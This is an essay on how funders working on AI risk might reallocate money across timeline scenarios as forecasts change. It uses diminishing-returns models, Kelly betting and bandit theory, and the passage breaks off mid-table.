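# Switching strategy at once or shifting resources gradually as AI timelines change

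## What there is to decide when timelines change

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will become capable enough to change civilisation. Foundations, charities and research groups that work on the risks of advanced AI plan around these forecasts, since a project that needs ten years to produce results does little good if the AI arrives in three. The forecasts change, sometimes by a lot in a few months, and each time the people in charge of money and staff have to decide how much to change their plans. They can pivot, which means moving most of an organisation's money or staff from one strategy to another all at once. Or they can reweight, which means changing the share of resources behind each possible range of arrival dates in small steps, as its probability changes.

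### Why a timeline is a distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) picks transformative AI as the event to forecast, meaning AI that brings dramatic change to the world. AI passes this rough threshold if it could take over from humanity were it misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), if it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or if it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because it matters for planning. People want their plans to pay off before AI reaches it, and the change is likely to disrupt whatever comes to fruition afterward.

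Nobody can predict the exact year of the event, and careful forecasters don't try. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet Ord set out a very wide forecast of his in March 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord split the same forecast by US presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord's own distribution is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

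Readers tend to treat a timeline forecast as a single date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive, and many news outlets took the year in its title as a precise prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note to the page saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

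Such forecasts can change quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. AI reaches that milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The date moved partly because of new measurements of coding agents and partly because Kokotajlo lowered the standard he thought a model had to meet.

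A bigger jump followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That timeline is very short, but it is still a distribution, with between a third and two thirds of the probability on 2028 or later.

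### Scenarios and the work that suits them

Planners can't write a separate plan for every year, so they divide the distribution into timeline scenarios, each a range of arrival dates that they treat as one case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, uses three: full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The world differs in each scenario. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, and one of the current leading American companies very likely builds the AI. By 2035, current AI will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and China may be ahead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

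The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines change over time, so it is safer to give dates. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant something like ten to twenty years, which is about what some defenders of long timelines say now.

Different kinds of work pay off at different speeds. Policy work inside AI companies is among the fastest, and Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists it as something that can matter even on very short timelines. Siméon Campos had earlier given a reason in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022). He argued that if AI matching human abilities came before 2030, one of the fewer than fifteen companies already trying would probably build it, so persuading them one by one was feasible. He expected more companies, and eventually governments, to join the race with every year of delay, so the same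 effort would reach a smaller share of those trying to build it.

Forethought also considers detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques better suited to short timelines. They fit an AI that resembles today's systems and become much less useful if the technology changes.

Building a research field is slow. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", a term Ord did not understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. A similar effort begun today would be well established by 2036 but of little use in 2028. Forethought also considers building an AI safety community in China more useful if advanced AI arrives late, both because the work takes time and because China's attitude to safety is then more likely to matter.

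Training students is also slow, because an undergraduate who takes an interest in AI safety may be many years from their best work, as simeon_c points out. But some of these students recruit others, and over twenty years that recruitment compounds.

Some work is hard to sort by timeline. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, whereas simeon_c put 70% on national policy having no strong positive effect if the AI came before 2030. A planner therefore has to judge both when the AI will arrive and which work suits each date, and new evidence about the date doesn't help settle which work suits it.

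### Three decisions that people run together

"Timelines have shortened, so we should change course" can mean at least three things.

The decision can be about what share of the money goes to each scenario. Ord recommends that governments and academics hedge by giving somewhat more weight to early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world is least prepared. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes how Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams are organized by theme and hedge across timelines. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* recommends a modest reweighting for funders in other fields who have no plan to switch to AI safety in the next six to twelve months. It advises them to keep their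 existing strategies but make more grants that would hold up if AI came fairly soon.

A funder can also change its spending rate, the share of its capital that it gives away in a year. It can double that rate without changing how it divides its spending among scenarios. Spending faster usually means accepting a lower funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which the funder will still make a grant. The fastest option is a spend-down, a plan to give away the whole endowment by some date. Funders may also have reasons to hurry other than a change in AI timelines. *we need unhobbled donors* urges individual donors to give early on the ground that a large wave of philanthropic money is coming and will arrive slowly and unevenly.

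The decision can also be about whether to start or close a particular organisation. These commitments are indivisible, meaning nobody can make them in part. simeon_c gives the example of an organisation that ought to exist, with founders who are good but not ideal. If the AI is far off, a funder does best to wait a couple of years for better founders. If it is near, waiting may mean the organisation never does anything.

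The distinction came up in the comments under simeon_c's post. alexrjl objected that having "a timeline" rather than a distribution is close to indefensible, and worried about high-variance gambles that look good only to people who are overconfident about dates. simeon_c agreed that big funders should hedge across the whole distribution, but thought this would demand too much of an individual or even an organisation. He thought they should instead pick a date and aim to have solved their part of the problem by then. Both positions can hold, because a funder can divide its budget more easily than a person can divide a career.

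How to divide resources and how fast to shift them are related questions. Delaney argues that it is easier to turn from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse, because if AI turns out to be far away, there will be time to make a new plan. This favors putting money into the short scenario now and the others later, but how strongly depends on how much long-timeline work can wait. Forethought warns that delaying some of it has drawbacks, and Delaney concedes that nobody can rush community building at the end.

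### Expected value, diminishing returns and fixed cost

A project's expected value is the good it would do in each scenario, multiplied by the chance of that scenario and added up. Ord estimates that a book takes five years to go from first plan to real influence, and that there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, making the book too late. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value he would have given it without considering AI. Ord had thought for a time that there wasn't room for another book, but he concluded from this calculation that he had overrated that argument.

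The answer is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. If AI that can do all white-collar work counts as transformative, the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies that the same book would retain between 35% and 65% of its value at the start of 2028, with four of its five years left.

How much to spend on a scenario depends on both its probability and its leverage, which is the good that a given amount of resources does if that scenario happens. If a dollar does three times as much good in a scenario with a 20% chance as in one with a 50% chance, the next dollar should go to the 20% scenario, since 0.2 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 1.

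Leverage falls as a programme receives more money. The first million dollars goes to the best people and the most obvious projects, and the tenth goes to something less good. Economists measure the strength of these diminishing returns with a number, eta, which is 0 when an extra dollar is always worth as much as the last, and 1 when each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. Returns may fall faster in some scenarios than in others. For example, Forethought finds it hard to see what could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars if timelines are short, because there would be little time to start projects or train researchers.

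A fixed cost is spending that a programme needs before it produces anything, whatever its later size. Examples are a director, a legal entity and a year of recruiting. Fixed costs create a minimum viable scale, below which the programme isn't worth running. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread money across programmes, because the first dollars in each achieve the most. But when a programme has fixed costs, its first dollars produce nothing, which is a reason to concentrate money in fewer programmes.

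### A funder with three programmes

Suppose a funder gives away $100 million a year through three programmes, one for each scenario, and the split matches the initial probabilities it gave those scenarios. Then new evidence arrives, like the evidence METR provided in 2026.

| Scenario | Programme | Old probability | New probability | Present budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (before 2030) | Policy inside AI companies; plans using existing techniques | 30% | 50% | $30 million |
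| Medium (2030–2039) | Training students and junior researchers | 40% | 30% | $40 million |
| Long (2040 or later) | Building a research field in China | 30% | 20% | $30 million |

In this case the chance of arrival before 2030 has gone up by twenty percentage points, which is a large change. Under alexrjl's rule of thumb, moving the median by two years shifts the chance of arrival before any given date by only a few percentage points.

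If the funder keeps its shares equal to its probabilities, $20 million moves into the short programme, $10 million from each of the other two. If it funds only the most likely scenario, the same evidence moves all $100 million from the medium programme to the short one. If it thinks its leverage is much higher in the long scenario, it might leave the long programme alone or even add to it. If the China programme needs $25 million a year to function, cutting it from $30 million to $20 million would close it, so the funder has to choose between keeping it near its present size and ending it.

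### What kinds of evidence can help

The best split can be calculated exactly, but only after someone estimates the probabilities, the leverage and the rate at which returns diminish. Simulations are more useful for deciding how fast to shift, because that calculation is too complicated for a formula. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) modelled an AI risk funder that goes from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones. Adopting the best new schedule raised the funder's utility, the model's measure of how well it does, by 40%; after the opposite change of mind, the gain was 20%. These results use Cook's best-guess inputs and assume a far more complete change of mind than the one in the table.

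There is little evidence about leverage except expert judgement. Taylor and MacAskill warn that one estimate that feeds into theirs could easily have given the opposite answer if it had been made on another day.

The record of past forecasts is evidence of how often a change of mind is later reversed. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's dates slipped later between 2023 and early 2026, and they have since come sharply forward. A funder that pivots at every change pays for the move each time. Experiments and company investment data show how people and firms adjust when conditions change, though a common habit may still be a bad one. The histories of funders and organisations show whether a gradual shift is practical and how much staff and time a pivot loses, but not how the same organisation would have fared with the other choice. Accounts and start-up budgets are perhaps more useful, since they show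 the fixed costs, which bear on whether the China programme could survive at $20 million.

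## Why diminishing returns favour gradual reallocation

The funder with three programmes could respond to the same evidence by moving $20 million, all $100 million, or nothing. The right amount depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra money falls as each programme receives more.

### The allocation rule

Write p for the probability of a scenario, v for the leverage of money spent on it, and w for the share of the budget it gets. Suppose a programme produces value equal to v × w^(1 − eta) / (1 − eta) if its scenario happens, and nothing otherwise. The expression looks odd, but it makes the value of the next dollar simple: v / w^eta. Doubling the budget halves that value when eta is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when eta is 2. (At exactly 1 the original expression divides by zero, and the logarithm of w takes its place.)

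The funder wants the largest expected value, so it chooses shares that add up to 1 and maximise

the sum over all scenarios of pᵢ × vᵢ × wᵢ^(1 − eta) / (1 − eta).

The next dollar in scenario i has an expected value of pᵢvᵢ / wᵢ^eta. If that is higher in the short programme than in the medium one, the funder gains by moving a dollar across. Each dollar it moves makes the next one worth less in the short programme and more in the medium one, so the gain shrinks. At the best split the next dollar has the same expected value everywhere. Call that value k. Then pᵢvᵢ / wᵢ^eta = k, which rearranges to wᵢ = (pᵢvᵢ / k)^(1/eta). Since k is the same for every scenario, it only scales the shares so that they add up to 1, which leaves

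wᵢ proportional to (pᵢ × vᵢ)^(1/eta).

So the funder multiplies each scenario's probability by its leverage, raises the result to the power 1/eta, and divides the budget in those proportions. If eta is 0.25, the power is 4. With equal leverage, the old probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% for short, medium and long timelines become 0.0081, 0.0256 and 0.0081, and the best split is about 19/61/19. Here are the best splits for other values of eta, in the same order.

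| Eta | Best split at the old probabilities | Best split at the new probabilities | Money that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/100/0 | 100/0/0 | $100 million |
| 0.25 | 19/61/19 | 87/11/2 | $67 million |
| 0.5 | 26/47/26 | 66/24/11 | $39 million |
| 1 | 30/40/30 | 50/30/20 | $20 million |
| 2 | 32/37/32 | 42/32/26 | $10 million |

The evidence is the same in every row. A pivot and a reweighting therefore differ only in degree, and how much a funder should shift depends on how fast returns diminish.

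The rule gives a sudden jump only when eta is exactly 0. Above that, a small enough change in probability moves only a small amount of money, but the response can still be very steep. Suppose there are only two scenarios and the probability of the short one rises from 45% to 55%. If eta is 1, the short programme's share also rises from 45% to 55%, but if eta is 0.1, it rises from 12% to 88%. An outsider who saw the accounts of a funder with eta at 0.1 once a year would probably conclude that it had switched strategy all at once.

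### How leverage changes the split

Few people who have thought about timelines believe the convenient assumption that leverage is equal across scenarios. Suppose the funder decides that its work in the long scenario has three times the leverage of its work in the other two. With eta at 1, the best split was 19/25/56 at the old probabilities and is 36/21/43 at the new ones. A funder that had followed the rule all along would now cut the long programme from $56 million to $43 million. But this funder ignored leverage and budgeted only $30 million for that programme, so it should add $13 million even though it has just learned that the long scenario is less likely. Most of the apparent response to new evidence would actually correct the funder's earlier failure to account for leverage.

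A low eta also magnifies mistakes about leverage. With eta at 1, a funder that overestimates one scenario's leverage by a factor of two spends twice as much there as it should, relative to the other programmes. With eta at 0.25, it spends sixteen times as much as it should. Taylor and MacAskill warn that one of their inputs could have come out the other way on a different day. Such a change would matter little to a funder whose returns diminish fast, but it could lead a funder whose returns barely diminish to put nearly all its money in the wrong place.

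### Kelly's horse race

The row for eta = 1, where each share equals the probability, matches an old result in the theory of gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who divides all his money among the horses in every race and wants his capital to grow as fast as possible over a long series of races. Kelly proved that the gambler should bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. Cover and Thomas (1991), in the standard textbook *Elements of Information Theory*, include an exercise in which a gambler always puts everything on the horse most likely to win a three-horse race. He will eventually go broke with probability one.

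The surprising part is what happens to the odds. Suppose horse i pays oᵢ dollars for each dollar bet, and the gambler puts a share bᵢ of his money on it. If it wins, his wealth is multiplied by bᵢ × oᵢ. The logarithm of a product is a sum, as the lecture notes in Georgia Tech's *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026) set out, so the quantity he wants to maximise splits in two:

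the sum of pᵢ × log(oᵢ), plus the sum of pᵢ × log(bᵢ).

The gambler has no control over the first sum. The second is largest when every bᵢ equals pᵢ, whatever the odds, so in Kelly's words he "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets".

*Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model* (Ferguson and Gilstein, 1985) gives an example that most people find hard to accept at first. Three horses have a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of winning, and they pay $100, $10 and $1.50 for each dollar bet. The best bets are 10%, 30% and 60% of the gambler's money, even though betting on the favourite loses money on average and he keeps only 90% of his fortune when it wins. Raising the payout on the first horse from $100 to $1,000 benefits the gambler but doesn't change his best bets.

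This is consistent with the allocation rule, under which more money goes where leverage is higher, because the odds multiply the gambler's dollars before he takes the logarithm, whereas leverage multiplies the value afterwards.

The China programme illustrates the difference. Suppose researchers there cost half as much as the funder expected. Each dollar then buys twice as much work, but the programme is also twice as far along its curve of diminishing returns. With log value, these two effects cancel, and the programme's share stays at 20%. Suppose instead that salaries are as expected, but the same work would do twice as much good if AI arrived late, perhaps because Chinese companies would be more likely to build it. This change in leverage moves the best split from 50/30/20 to 42/25/33, and the China programme gets $33 million.

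The cancellation is exact only when eta is 1. Ferguson and Gilstein also solved the race for other values. In the notation used here, when the gambler stakes everything, each share in their solution is proportional to (pᵢ × oᵢ^(1 − eta))^(1/eta). The table below applies this formula to a case where the funder finds that a programme's dollars, or its leverage, are twice what it thought.

| Eta | Spending relative to other programmes if each dollar buys twice as much | Spending relative to other programmes if leverage doubles |
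|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 times as much | 16 times as much |
| 1 | No change | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 0.7 times as much | 1.4 times as much |

When returns diminish quickly (eta above 1), a programme that becomes cheaper to run should get less money. It soon achieves most of what money can achieve there, and the funder can spend the savings elsewhere. Expecting money to go further if timelines are long is therefore a weak reason to fund work for that scenario, unless returns diminish slowly. If the same amount of work would do more good in that scenario, that is a reason to fund it whatever the value of eta.

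Kelly's reason for using the logarithm doesn't carry over to grants. His gambler cares about the logarithm because he reinvests his winnings, so his capital multiplies from race to race. Kelly added that if the gambler's wife let him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the horse with the best expected return. A grant for policy work doesn't pay back capital for the next round. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* goes further and argues that nearly every good case for the Kelly rule depends on money having roughly logarithmic value, a question that is harder for altruists than for gamblers. The funder in the example needs a different kind of reason, based on how research and policy work respond to money.

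### How fast returns to research diminish

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical argument that returns diminish roughly logarithmically. He considers an area with many problems, such as a research field or a set of policy changes to lobby for. He assumes that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many at each order of magnitude, and that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable to solve.

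Suppose there are ten problems that cost about $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost about $1 million each and ten that cost about $10 million each, and that each group delivers about the same total benefit. If researchers start with the cheapest problems, the first ten take $1 million, the next ten take $10 million and the last ten take $100 million. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds roughly the same benefit, which is what logarithmic returns mean.

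Researchers often can't tell in advance which problems are easy, so they don't work in order of difficulty. Cotton-Barratt checks two extremes. In the first, researchers know everything and choose the problems that offer the most benefit for the resources required, and returns are again close to logarithmic over a central range. In the second, they know nothing and work on every problem at once, and returns diminish more slowly. In a spreadsheet model of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, the value of the next unit of resources falls by a factor of only 1.4 when spending doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. This corresponds to an eta of about 0.5, at which the example funder moves $39 million instead of $20 million.

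Cotton-Barratt doubts that this matters much in practice. Returns decline slowly in the model because the researchers run out of problems and concentrate on those that remain, but in most real fields answering questions raises new ones. When he doubled the number of problems to 200, the fall was 1.9, which is nearly logarithmic.

Cotton-Barratt's other caveats are more troubling for work on AI risk. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and some people who work on AI safety hope for such a discovery. He also expects the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field. AI governance is only about ten years old, and a Chinese AI safety field would be younger. The model also leaves out time, although returns may fall faster when timelines are short. In that case eta differs between scenarios and the simple formula no longer applies, though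 the funder should still equalise the expected value of the next dollar.

Some data support the theory. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds evidence for it in drug approvals, quality of life and the falling costs that come with industrial experience. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found research productivity declining almost everywhere they looked, by about 5% a year for crop seeds and 6.8% a year for computer chips. But it is hard to estimate eta from such figures, because the result depends on what one counts as output. According to an OECD book, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, while the research effort behind the doublings has grown nearly twentyfold. Counting doublings gives steeply diminishing returns, whereas counting transistors gives increasing returns, because their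 number has grown millions of times over for twenty times the effort. There is no agreed unit of progress for AI safety.

A funder's search for good grants could also produce diminishing returns. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, if the quality of giving opportunities follows a power law (a few are extremely good and many are mediocre), total value follows the formula used here, with a constant eta. The post reports that in 2021 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, used an eta of 0.375 to model the returns to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money mainly to global health. Open Philanthropy later described its view of grantmaking returns as "logarithmic by default", though the post suggests this may have been partly for mathematical convenience.

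Returns can diminish even faster than this. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers someone who generates many proposals at random and keeps the best. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best one grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of proposals. It can grow faster if a few proposals are far better than the rest and the person choosing can recognise them. Similarly, how much another hundred applications would help a grantmaker depends on whether anyone could spot the outstanding one.

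With GiveWell's eta of 0.375, the example funder's best split would go from 24/52/24 to 74/19/6, which means moving about $50 million. The evidence doesn't rule out an eta on either side of 1, so moving anywhere from $10 million to $50 million is defensible. Any move in that range is a large change for the organisations that get the money, but it leaves all three programmes open.

Cotton-Barratt's argument is about all the money in an area, but a donor who provides 1% of it hardly changes the value of the next dollar, so for that donor eta is close to 0. Suppose the $100 million in the example is all the spending on the three kinds of work, and the other funders keep their split at 30/40/30. With log value and the new probabilities, a newcomer should put roughly its first $37 million entirely into the short programme, because until then the next dollar is worth more there than in the medium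 programme. Ferguson and Gilstein found the same pattern for an investor who keeps his original wealth whatever happens, and so already has something in every outcome. With an eta of 2 he bet on all four outcomes in their example, and with an eta of 0.1 he put nothing on two of them. A field may therefore do best to reweight its overall spending while some of its donors fund work for only one scenario.

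### Work that pays off in several scenarios

We have assumed so far that each dollar helps in only one scenario, but some work helps in nearly all of them. Delaney thinks US government policy work is an example. Suppose the funder can also pay for this general work, and that a dollar spent on it does as much good in each of the three scenarios as some fraction of a dollar spent on work specialised for that scenario.

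In the horse-race model, general work is like cash the gambler doesn't bet, which he keeps whichever horse wins. Kelly worked out when to hold cash, and his solution applies directly with log value and equal leverage. If a general dollar is worth less than a third of a specialised one, the funder should never spend on general work, because splitting that dollar equally among the three specialised programmes does better in every scenario. If a general dollar's value, as a fraction of a specialised one's, is higher than the probability of the most likely scenario, the funder should do only general work.

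If the fraction is a half, the funder starts with the whole $100 million in general work, because the most likely scenario has only a 40% chance. The new evidence raises the short scenario's probability to 50%, which is still not more than a half, so the funder moves nothing. If the fraction is 0.4, the funder again starts with only general work, but moves about $17 million of it into the short programme after the new evidence. The more a funder's portfolio works across scenarios, the less the funder should change it each time timelines are revised.

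The cost of moving resources also makes the best move smaller, at least when that cost grows with the amount moved, as severance pay and retraining might. Iyengar and Cover (2000), in *Growth Optimal Investment in Horse Race Markets with Costs*, added a charge on every sale and purchase to Kelly's race. In their example, three assets are equally likely to pay off, and after each round the investor has all his wealth in the one that did. Without costs, he would move back to a third in each. When each sale and purchase costs 20%, he stops with 43% in the winner and 29% in each of the others. A fixed cost, which the funder would pay in full however little it moved, would have a very different effect.

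### Cutoffs when returns don't diminish

Economists who study experimentation have found the same divide between sudden and gradual change. Their standard model is a two-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with two levers. The safe arm pays a known amount. The risky arm is either good or worthless, and the only way to find out is to pull it and wait for a breakthrough. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a version in which one breakthrough proves that the risky arm is good. The longer the planner pulls it without one, the less likely the arm is to be good.

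The working-paper version by Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) sets out the best policy for a planner who works alone. Her expected payoff is linear in the effort she gives to the risky arm, so she gains nothing by splitting her effort between the two arms. She puts all her effort into the risky arm while her belief that it is good stays above a cutoff, and moves permanently to the safe arm when her belief falls below that cutoff.

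Suppose the safe arm pays 1 a year, a good risky arm pays an average of 2, breakthroughs on a good arm come about once in ten years, and the planner discounts the future at 10% a year. If she cared only about immediate income, she would quit the risky arm as soon as her belief that it is good fell below one half. But she might learn something valuable by continuing, so the best cutoff is lower, at one third. If she starts at one half and no breakthrough comes, her belief declines a little every day for about seven years while her effort stays at 100%, and then her effort drops to zero at once. A team whose members pool their interests also switches all at once, from everyone using the risky arm to no one using it. With four members the cutoff falls to one sixth, because each person's discovery helps the other three.

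*Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-Time Breakthrough Bandit Models* (Hu and Zou, 2025) studies a planner who commits effort for a whole period at a time. Within a period, each extra hour adds less to the chance of a breakthrough than the hour before, so the best policy generally divides effort between the two arms. As periods pass without a breakthrough, the planner keeps cutting effort on the risky arm, but never to zero. A foundation that sets its budget once a year is closer to this model than to one in which a planner can switch at any instant.

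The parallel with timelines is limited because the planner in these models learns about the risky arm only by using it, while funders learn most of what they know about AI timelines from forecasts and measurements that they would get however they spent their money. Funders therefore have no reason to keep a programme going just to learn when AI will arrive, although they may have reason to run a small one to learn whether it works.

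## Kelly sizing for altruistic funders

The gambler in Kelly's horse race bets all his money every time. Kelly's rule is better known from a simpler game, in which the gambler can keep some money back. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and he can bet on heads at even money, so he either wins or loses the amount he bets.

### Staking 20% on a 60% coin

If the gambler stakes a share f of his wealth, heads multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. The average logarithm of the multiplier is

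0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

This is largest where 0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), which gives f = 0.2, so he should stake 20%. For a coin with chance p of heads, the Kelly stake is 2p − 1 at even money and p − (1 − p) / b at odds of b to 1.

In five typical flips he wins three times and loses twice. If he stakes 20% of his wealth each time, it is multiplied by 1.2³ × 0.8², a gain of about 11%. If he stakes 40%, the multiplier is 1.4³ × 0.6², and he loses about 1% even though the odds favoured him on every flip. The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 flips.

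| Stake on each flip | Median result | Mean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,300 | $9,500 |
| 20% | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | $12 | $266 billion |
| 100% | $0 | $14 trillion trillion |

The mean keeps rising with the stake, but more and more of it comes from lucky runs that almost nobody will have. In the last row, all of it comes from 300 consecutive heads. A bankroll typically stops growing at about twice the Kelly stake and shrinks above that (Zvi 2018, *Kelly criterion*).

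People overbet even when they know the odds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on this coin, with winnings capped at $250. A player who staked a constant 10% to 20% of their money on each flip had a 95% chance of reaching the cap, but only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. The players staked 15% on average, but they swung between very small and very large bets, and 18 of them staked everything on a single flip.

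### Transformative AI arrives only once

The case against overbetting depends on there being many bets, so that wins and losses occur in roughly their expected proportions. A funder that divides its money among timeline scenarios is betting on a single event, the arrival of advanced AI. It may revise its forecast every quarter and its budget every year, but the same event settles all its bets.

The funder with $100 million assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to short, medium and long timelines. If each dollar did the same amount of good in the scenario it was meant for, spending everything on the short-timelines programme would put an expected $50 million into the programme that turned out to be needed. The Kelly split of 50/30/20 would put in only $38 million (0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20). The funder would give up almost a quarter of its expected impact to avoid ruin, even though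 it has no later bets to save money for.

*Local memes against geometric rationality* makes a similar point about people who think the world may end soon. With only a few rounds of betting left, optimising for the long run is hard to justify. The post instead defends Kelly on grounds of fairness, which its author admits is a nonstandard reading.

An endowment's returns do compound from year to year, so a foundation that expects to invest for decades has a reason to care about long-run growth. One that expects transformative AI by 2030 has only a few years of compounding left. In either case, the growth rate of a foundation's investments doesn't determine how to divide its grants, so the case for a Kelly split of grants has to rest on diminishing returns.

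### Is Kelly only log utility?

Some dispute that the Kelly rule needs an assumption about the value of money. Kelly wrote that the logarithm had nothing to do with how his gambler valued money. The probabilist Breiman later proved that maximising the expected logarithm gives the fastest long-run growth.

The blogger SimonM defends this view in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*. A stock that either gains 50% or loses 40% each day, with equal chances, gains 5% a day on average, yet one gain and one loss together turn $100 into $90. An investor who puts only 10% of his money into it each day turns $100 into $100.80 over the same two days. SimonM thinks this is a good reason to bet cautiously, even for people who don't know their utility function. He also cites a result that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time.

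Abram Demski replied in *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* that repeating the bet changes nothing for someone who values money linearly. If the bets are independent, the expected final wealth is the product of the expected multipliers, so the bettor maximises it by maximising each multiplier, which means staking everything every time. This bettor will almost certainly go broke, but has a higher expected wealth than the Kelly bettor.

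Demski also objects to planning for the typical outcome. In his example, a player starts with $100 and stakes half his money on each of 100 fair flips that pay back three times the stake. Heads doubles his money and tails halves it, so with exactly 50 heads he breaks even. But he ends with $400 if he gets 51 heads and $25 if he gets 49, which average $212.50. Planning only for the 50-head case therefore ignores most of the expected money.

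The economist Paul Samuelson had made related objections for decades. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) concedes that Kelly betting maximises expected utility only for someone with logarithmic utility, and that no series of bets is long enough to guarantee a good result. In 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%, the unluckiest Kelly bettor turned $1,000 into $18. Ziemba still recommends Kelly betting to investors who want long-run growth and can tolerate the swings.

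A possible middle position comes from *Why Bet Kelly?*, which argues that for many final goals, the value of money in hand is roughly logarithmic while there are still good bets to come. Demski had hoped to prove something similar, but gave up when he learned of a result by the economist Jan Mossin, who had shown that a whole family of utility functions, not only the logarithm, keep their shape however many bets lie ahead.

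A funder doesn't have to settle this dispute, because grants don't compound, and the growth argument assumes that winnings do. John Wentworth, commenting on SimonM's post, noted that Kelly isn't optimal when returns add up instead of multiplying. He gave the example of traders whose opportunities are too small to absorb twice as much money.

### The case for treating money as linear

People in the debate about altruists and risk disagree about how quickly the good done by extra money declines. None of them recommends that an altruist prefer a small certain good to a larger expected one.

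Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, thought the returns to altruistic spending diminished very slowly. In a Twitter thread, he imagined having $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times whatever he staked. The Kelly stake is about $10,000. He said he would stake more like $50,000, because he planned to give his money away and the world's problems could absorb trillions of dollars. He argued that, on that scale, there was essentially no reason to be cautious with thousands or even millions. He would hold back half only because someone who loses everything can't take later opportunities.

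Bankman-Fried went much further in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the first, and asked if he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said yes, with some conditions about the new Earths being real and separate. Ten rounds raise the expected number of Earths by 22% but leave a 1 in 840 chance that any exist.

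Even if the arithmetic in the thread is right, the argument is flawed because a large problem can have few good projects to fund. AI safety might deserve a trillion dollars, but if the field has $100 million and only a few experienced people to hire, its returns can diminish long before the problem is solved.

### Donors who supply 1% of the money

Bankman-Fried's conclusion is more convincing for small donors, for a reason that also appears in *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a post about personal finance. Kelly applies to total wealth, including future earnings. On an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning, it recommends staking half of that total. Someone who can count on future earnings worth 20% of their current wealth should therefore stake 60% of their current wealth. If their future earnings are worth as much as their current wealth, they should stake all of it.

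For a donor, the other funders' money is like those future earnings. Suppose other funders still split their $99 million 30/40/30 between work aimed at short, medium and long timelines, but the probabilities of those timelines are now 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose also that value is logarithmic for the field as a whole, and that a new donor has $1 million to give.

If value grows with the logarithm of total spending, the next dollar in a scenario is worth the scenario's probability divided by what everyone already spends on that scenario. Here are the figures before the donor gives anything.

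| Scenario | Probability | Others' spending | Value of the next dollar (long = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
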